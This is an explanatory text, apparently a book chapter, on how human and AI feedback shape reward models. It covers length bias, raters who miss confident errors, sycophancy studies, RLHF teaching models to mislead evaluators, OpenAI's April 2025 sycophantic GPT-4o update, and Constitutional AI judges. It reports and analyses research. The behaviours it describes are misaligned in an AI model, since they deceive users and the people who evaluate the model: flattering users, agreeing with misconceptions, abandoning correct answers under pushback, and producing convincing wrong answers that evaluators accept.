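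Human raters in WebGPT preferred longer answers only slightly, choosing them 56 percent of the time, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. This can happen when length is the easiest pattern to learn. A reward model that learned only this slight preference would score answers by length alone. Singhal and colleagues found something close to this in their reward models, which stayed near 50–50 on most training pairs. When the models made confident predictions, right or wrong, they mostly favoured the longer response.

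The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen length. AI judges, used in place of human raters, preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64 percent for the model trained for length and 63 percent for ordinary PPO. The judges may have had a length bias, but they weren't just choosing the longer text. When the starting WebGPT model wrote eight responses and a program picked the longest, the judges preferred it only 48 percent of the time, even though it was longer on average than the responses of the model trained for length.

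### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with an added instruction that raters didn't see. One version asked for a cautious, uncertain response and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 responses and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves.

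| Requested style | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses and the most in the cautious ones, but the reverse was true. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

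The researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, so their percentages are rough, and they acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors even in responses generated without a special instruction.

Other crowdworkers rated the responses for overall quality, and these ratings rose with how assertive a response seemed (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward confidence. But in a separate test, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalize refusals much more than factual errors.

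### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word originally described people who were insincere for personal gain. The word suggests a motive, but here it describes only a pattern in the responses.

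*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest influences. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being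 chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. When two responses were otherwise equal, raters therefore tended to choose the one closer to the user's views, though they didn't prefer agreement to truth in general.

In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave a higher score to a persuasive response that agreed with the user than to a brief correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the most plausible misconceptions the agreeable response scored higher 45 percent of the time. The test was hard because each agreeable response was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

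Crowdworkers who compared responses that agreed with a misconception to responses that corrected it and explained why also usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became more plausible. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices. They had no internet access and apparently couldn't always tell which argument was true.

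### Do ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters miss subtle errors, training on their judgements could remove obvious errors but leave the subtle ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models based on human judgements. They trained another to write short programs, using an automatic imitation of the way people check programs.

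Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program, judged responses from before and after training. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which model had written each response.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
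| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the responses were hardly any more accurate. The evaluators spent at least as much time on each response as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong responses misled people far less often. The same training method worked with a better reward, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

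The language models had about 7 billion weights and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the exact increases may not apply elsewhere. But the result undermines a common way of measuring progress, which is to ask people similar to the original raters whether a model has improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

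The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

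The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 2 from the main reward and 1 from the reward based on clicks, while a flattering answer gets 1 and 3. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.4. If the main reward's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6, though neither reward has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

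Having a large number of users did not correct for a preference that many of them shared. The users may have been right about what they liked at that moment. In its first post, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure clicks, choices between two answers and how much people use ChatGPT, so they could easily favour the same agreeable responses as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong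 decision.

The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates with volunteers first, and base training more on long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using clicks. Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT researcher who had left OpenAI by then, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

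### How much of this is the raters' fault?

Raters are clearly part of the problem when a confident tone hides factual errors, because Hosking and colleagues measured their judgements directly, without a reward model. The reward model seems to have contributed more than the raters to the length bias.

It is harder to tell how much of Sharma and colleagues' results came from the raters. Claude 2's reward model scored agreement above a brief correction 95 percent of the time, but the crowdworkers never judged that pair of responses. The reward model had also been trained partly on an AI's judgements of harmlessness.

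Instructions to raters can create a shared bias or reduce one. OpenAI told its raters to reward honesty about uncertainty, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much, whereas the usual problem is overconfidence. But Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, and the workers still missed most errors.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so some of it comes from earlier training. Reinforcement learning should have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalized it, but some forms increased. Other studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic after pretraining alone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of this disagreement comes from counting only how often an answer changes.

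A model changes its answer when a user's claim outweighs that answer's original lead, measured as a difference in log-probability. If a claim reduces the lead by 2, a model whose answer leads by 3 will keep it, while one whose answer leads by 1 will switch, even though the claim influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead and the influence separately in 13 models with 7 or 8 billion weights, taken from different stages of training.

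They found that moving towards a user's suggested answer and abandoning an answer after the user objects have different origins. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models with only pretraining moved towards it, and they moved more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When the user just expressed doubt about an answer the model had already given, models with only pretraining mostly kept it, while every model with further training gave it up more often.

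Some of those further-trained models had been through supervised fine-tuning but no training on comparisons. Raters' comparisons therefore can't be the only cause, unless the example responses came from other models that had learned the habit from comparisons. Yao and colleagues also cite Blank and colleagues, who found that the tendency to give in when challenged grows mainly during preference training.

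The 2023 studies of length, confidence and sycophancy used models now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how large these biases are today. Yao and colleagues' study is from October 2026 but covers only small open models, and companies publish little about the biases in their own preference data. The problem hasn't gone away, though, since OpenAI was still asking its Project Lily reviewers for less flattery in September 2026.

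Measuring sycophancy is also difficult. Batzner and colleagues found five working definitions of it and noted that researchers don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports that three proposed types of sycophancy produce very similar text but differ clearly in the model's internal processing. Correcting one type may therefore leave the others in place.

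### Can better ratings fix it?

The researchers' own checks in Hosking and colleagues' study suggest that experts find more errors than crowdworkers do. But the people Wen and colleagues hired were skilled too, and training the model still made them less accurate at judging its outputs. Experts also need enough time to use their knowledge.

Giving raters more time doesn't fully solve the problem. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on judgements of arguments that people had made with no time limit. The language model trained with it misled later evaluators at least as much as the one trained with a reward model based on general preferences. The original raters had judged arguments by people and by GPT-4, so they couldn't correct the new arguments that appeared during training. Collecting judgements of those new arguments might have helped, but the experiment didn't test that.

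The evidence on fact-checking tools is incomplete. Hosking and colleagues encouraged people to look things up and Sharma and colleagues prevented it, but neither study compared the same task with and without the tools. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study may not have bothered to check, in which case paying them for time spent checking could matter more than giving them a search engine.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave specific errors more weight in their overall mark if they first checked the response for those errors. But the raters didn't judge each criterion independently. When shown a response to a different prompt, they correctly marked it down for relevance. They also marked it down for factual accuracy, which had nothing to do with the prompt, apparently because a bad overall impression affected every mark.

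Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length, and none worked on all three datasets. On two of them, subtracting a penalty for long responses kept the reward from improving. Another correction removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. It worked well on Stack, where the new model's responses were much shorter and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO model's 57 percent of the time. On RLCD it did worse than ordinary PPO, and on WebGPT it left the reward model little better than chance at predicting preferences.

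A more promising method added artificial comparisons in which a rejected response to the given prompt ranked above a response to a different prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length without reducing the reward model's accuracy. The language model trained on it wrote responses averaging 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges liked them about as much. On RLCD, however, responses became longer and the judges liked them less.

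Developers can also change how they use an existing reward model. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it, which made it favour agreeable responses less often. They compared this with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 responses. The ordinary reward model picked one that agreed with the user about 75 percent of the time. The ideal judge did so about 25 percent of the time, presumably because there was no truthful response to pick in those cases.

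## When an AI does the judging, whose judgement is it?

When a language model does the raters' job, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does, while the rest of the training stays the same. The important questions are then how closely the judging model's preferences match people's and how its biases affect the model being trained.

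### How a model compares two responses

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used AI judgements to make a chatbot less harmful. For each comparison, a program gives the judge a text containing a conversation, a written criterion, two possible replies marked A and B, and the words "The answer is:". The program takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. If they are 0.45 and 0.30, it records 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A human rater's choice would be recorded simply as A, but here the reward model is trained towards 0.6, which worked much better than rounding it up to 1.

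The criteria came from a list of 16 principles, which the researchers called a constitution. The program picked one at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The order in which an AI judge sees the two responses can affect the result, especially if the judge is a small model. To reduce this effect, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. A response that gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second ends up with 0.55.

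Developers can also have the judge write out its reasons before choosing. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, this raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 76.1 to 77.5 percent. When Bai and colleagues tried it, the judge usually named a winner in its written reasons, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by keeping every recorded probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

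### What the first experiments found

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a model answered provocative prompts, critiqued each answer based on one of the principles, and rewrote the answer. The researchers then trained a second model to imitate the rewritten answers. Comparisons came only in the next stage, when an AI made them and the researchers used them to train the second model further.

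People still supplied about 43 percent of the reward model's training data. The model learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness.

Crowdworkers found the finished model significantly less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It also rarely dodged questions, whereas the older model often gave stock refusals. But the comparison favoured the new model, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers whose labels trained the older model had no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better criteria, which human raters could have followed too.

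Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. They trained one copy of a small model on human labels and another on labels from a larger model, then had people judge the outputs.

| Task and measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
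| Harmless dialogue: responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-feedback model's summaries 50 percent of the time and its dialogue 52 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The result for harmlessness is harder to interpret, because a model that refused every request would score 100 percent. Weaknesses in the human labels, which came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, may also have lowered the score of the model trained on them.

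The judge agreed with human labels on 78 percent of summary pairs, slightly above the 73 to 77 percent agreement between raters and researchers in the original summaries project. But Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the rater was very confident. Those pairs are probably easier, so the figures don't show that the judge was better than a person.

### Checklists and automatic checks

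AI feedback started with comparisons, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now also use rubrics, which are checklists for judging a response. Suppose someone asks for an email declining a wedding invitation. A rubric might give 3 points for declining clearly, 1 for thanking the couple and 1 for not inventing an excuse. A judge answers yes or no to each item. An email that declines clearly and thanks the couple but invents a business trip gets 4 points out of 5, or a reward of 0.8.

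The checklist shows a developer why the email lost a point, which a comparison wouldn't. The developer can also put each question to the judge separately, so that a failure on one item doesn't affect the scores on the others. But somebody has to decide how much each item counts, for example that clarity is worth three times as much as honesty about the reason.

For mathematics and code, a program can replace the judge. It compares the final answer with a stored solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

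People still choose the problems, the stored solutions and the tests. If the tests for a sorting program never include a repeated number, a program that deletes repeats will pass them all. Checking only the final answer also gives a clear explanation and a confusing one the same reward.

As with jokes and summaries, no such check exists for whether a condolence letter has the right tone or whether a chatbot should refuse a borderline request. Training on these tasks still requires human preferences or a judge model that imitates them. Checklists extend automatic training to some of these tasks, but only where someone can write down what makes an answer good.

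### How much do the written criteria decide?

AI feedback lets a few people change a great many judgements. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. With human raters, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

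The people who write the criteria don't fully control the judgements, though. Someone who agrees that a reply should sound wise and friendly may still not know which of two replies fits that description better. The judge model decides such cases using what it has learned from human writing and from earlier training by its developers.

Lee and colleagues' tests suggest that this part is large. Giving the judge detailed rating instructions, instead of just asking which summary was better, raised its agreement with human labels by only 1.3 percentage points. For helpful and harmless dialogue, the change was less than a point. Replacing the largest judge with the smallest lowered agreement on summaries from 78.0 to 62.7 percent. Agreement is a limited measure, since two sets of instructions could match the human labels equally often but on different pairs. Still, the choice of judge clearly mattered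 more here than the wording of the instructions.

In another of their experiments, the judge and the model in training started as the same model. The judge rated each new response from 1 to 10, and those ratings served directly as rewards. People preferred the trained model's dialogue to the original's 66 percent of the time, although this training used no human judgements of responses. The improvement had to come from what the model had already learned but didn't reliably use when writing.

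Human raters sometimes train the AI judge as well. According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, documents seen by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a Google system to rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters.

People also supply the answers that developers use to test a judge. Before training their chatbot, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could pick the better reply in 438 comparisons. The researchers had written those comparisons and decided the right answers themselves.

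### One judge or many?

One argument for AI feedback is consistency. A model doesn't get tired, so it can apply the same criteria to the 182,831st pair as to the first. The order of the two outputs can still affect its judgement, but developers can measure and partly correct this effect.

Consistency is a drawback when the judge is wrong, because a single judge can repeat the same error throughout the dataset, as if every rater had made it. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principles made their reward model more robust, but the same judge still interpreted all 16. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify a judge's biases, and they recommend keeping trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

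The main objection to AI feedback is that it moves decisions from dozens of raters to whoever writes the criteria. That is partly right, but small groups of researchers already wrote the instructions that raters followed. The bigger change is the loss of the raters' own interpretations of those instructions. Raters from several countries may understand "polite" differently, and some of that variety ends up in the data.

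In return, the criteria become easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that people can read 16 principles if the developer publishes them, but nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. They also argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if the principles stay hidden. They admit that their own choice was "fairly ad hoc", and say that a larger group should rewrite the principles and adapt them to where people will use the model.

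In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own list, and the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as helpful as one trained on Anthropic's. The participants influenced the criteria, but Anthropic still edited their statements into a usable form and chose the model that would apply the criteria.

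### A small judge trained on human labels

An AI judge can also learn its criteria from raters' choices instead of a written list. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model (125 million weights) as a reward model on part of Anthropic's human comparisons. They used it to label the remaining pairs, then trained a model about ten times its size on those labels with DPO.

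The larger model didn't learn equally from every label. Each comparison had a weight based on the gap between the judge's two scores:

weight = 2 × σ(gap) − 1

A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, while a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05, so pairs the judge could hardly tell apart have little effect.

With human labels for 20 percent of the data, or about 34,000 comparisons, the method scored 70.3 percent, while ordinary DPO with all the human labels scored 69.7 percent. In a wider test with 30 percent of the labels, which also used a second small judge with 500 million weights, the method beat full human labelling in seven of eight cases, by 1.0 to 12.3 points, and lost the eighth by 2.0.

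These results are surprising because the small judges agreed with the human labels only 63 to 69 percent of the time. One likely explanation is that the raters' individual errors partly cancelled out in the judge's training, as they probably did in Anthropic's own reward model, and that the weighting reduced the influence of doubtful cases. The same weighting would also reduce the influence of pairs on which raters reasonably disagree.

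The percentages measure how often an existing reward model scored the trained model's response above its starting model's, so they don't show that people would prefer the results. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The starting models also differed, because each had first learned to imitate the responses its own labels favoured. If the small judge's labels produced a worse starting model, that model would have been easier to beat.

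### When paid raters use AI

Some human labels may already be AI judgements. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The report draws on internal documents and anonymous interviews. Three contractors said the rules forbid AI, and two of them said people had lost work over it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which hires some of these workers, confirmed that it bans the practice and removes people who do it.

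This is good evidence that raters sometimes use AI, but it doesn't establish how many do. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but gave no number. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, describes similar behaviour among people who train AI models. One worker said that only the most careless get caught. Another began by using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income.

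Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. According to the documents Cox obtained, they must not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Most of these signs appear only in written critiques, so a rater who copies a chatbot's choice between two responses and waits a few minutes may be impossible to identify.

Both articles mention model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this is a worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10 percent human data can prevent it. In comparison data, a smaller share of AI judgements could still matter. Suppose people are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, but a fifth of raters copy a chatbot that picks the long one 90 percent of the time. The long answer then gets 58 percent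 of the labels and scores 0.32 higher. If β is 0.1 and both answers start out equally likely, the ideal solution makes the long answer about 25 times as probable as the short one.

Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, but doubted it made much difference with hundreds of other raters. One such rater would have little effect. If raters normally choose the better response 90 percent of the time and one in 100 always chooses the worse one, the gap in scores falls only from 2.20 to 2.10. A rater who supplies a large share of the labels would do more harm.

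Hidden AI use can also mislead developers who test an AI judge against human labels. If the raters got their answers from a chatbot, a high agreement rate only shows that two models gave similar answers.
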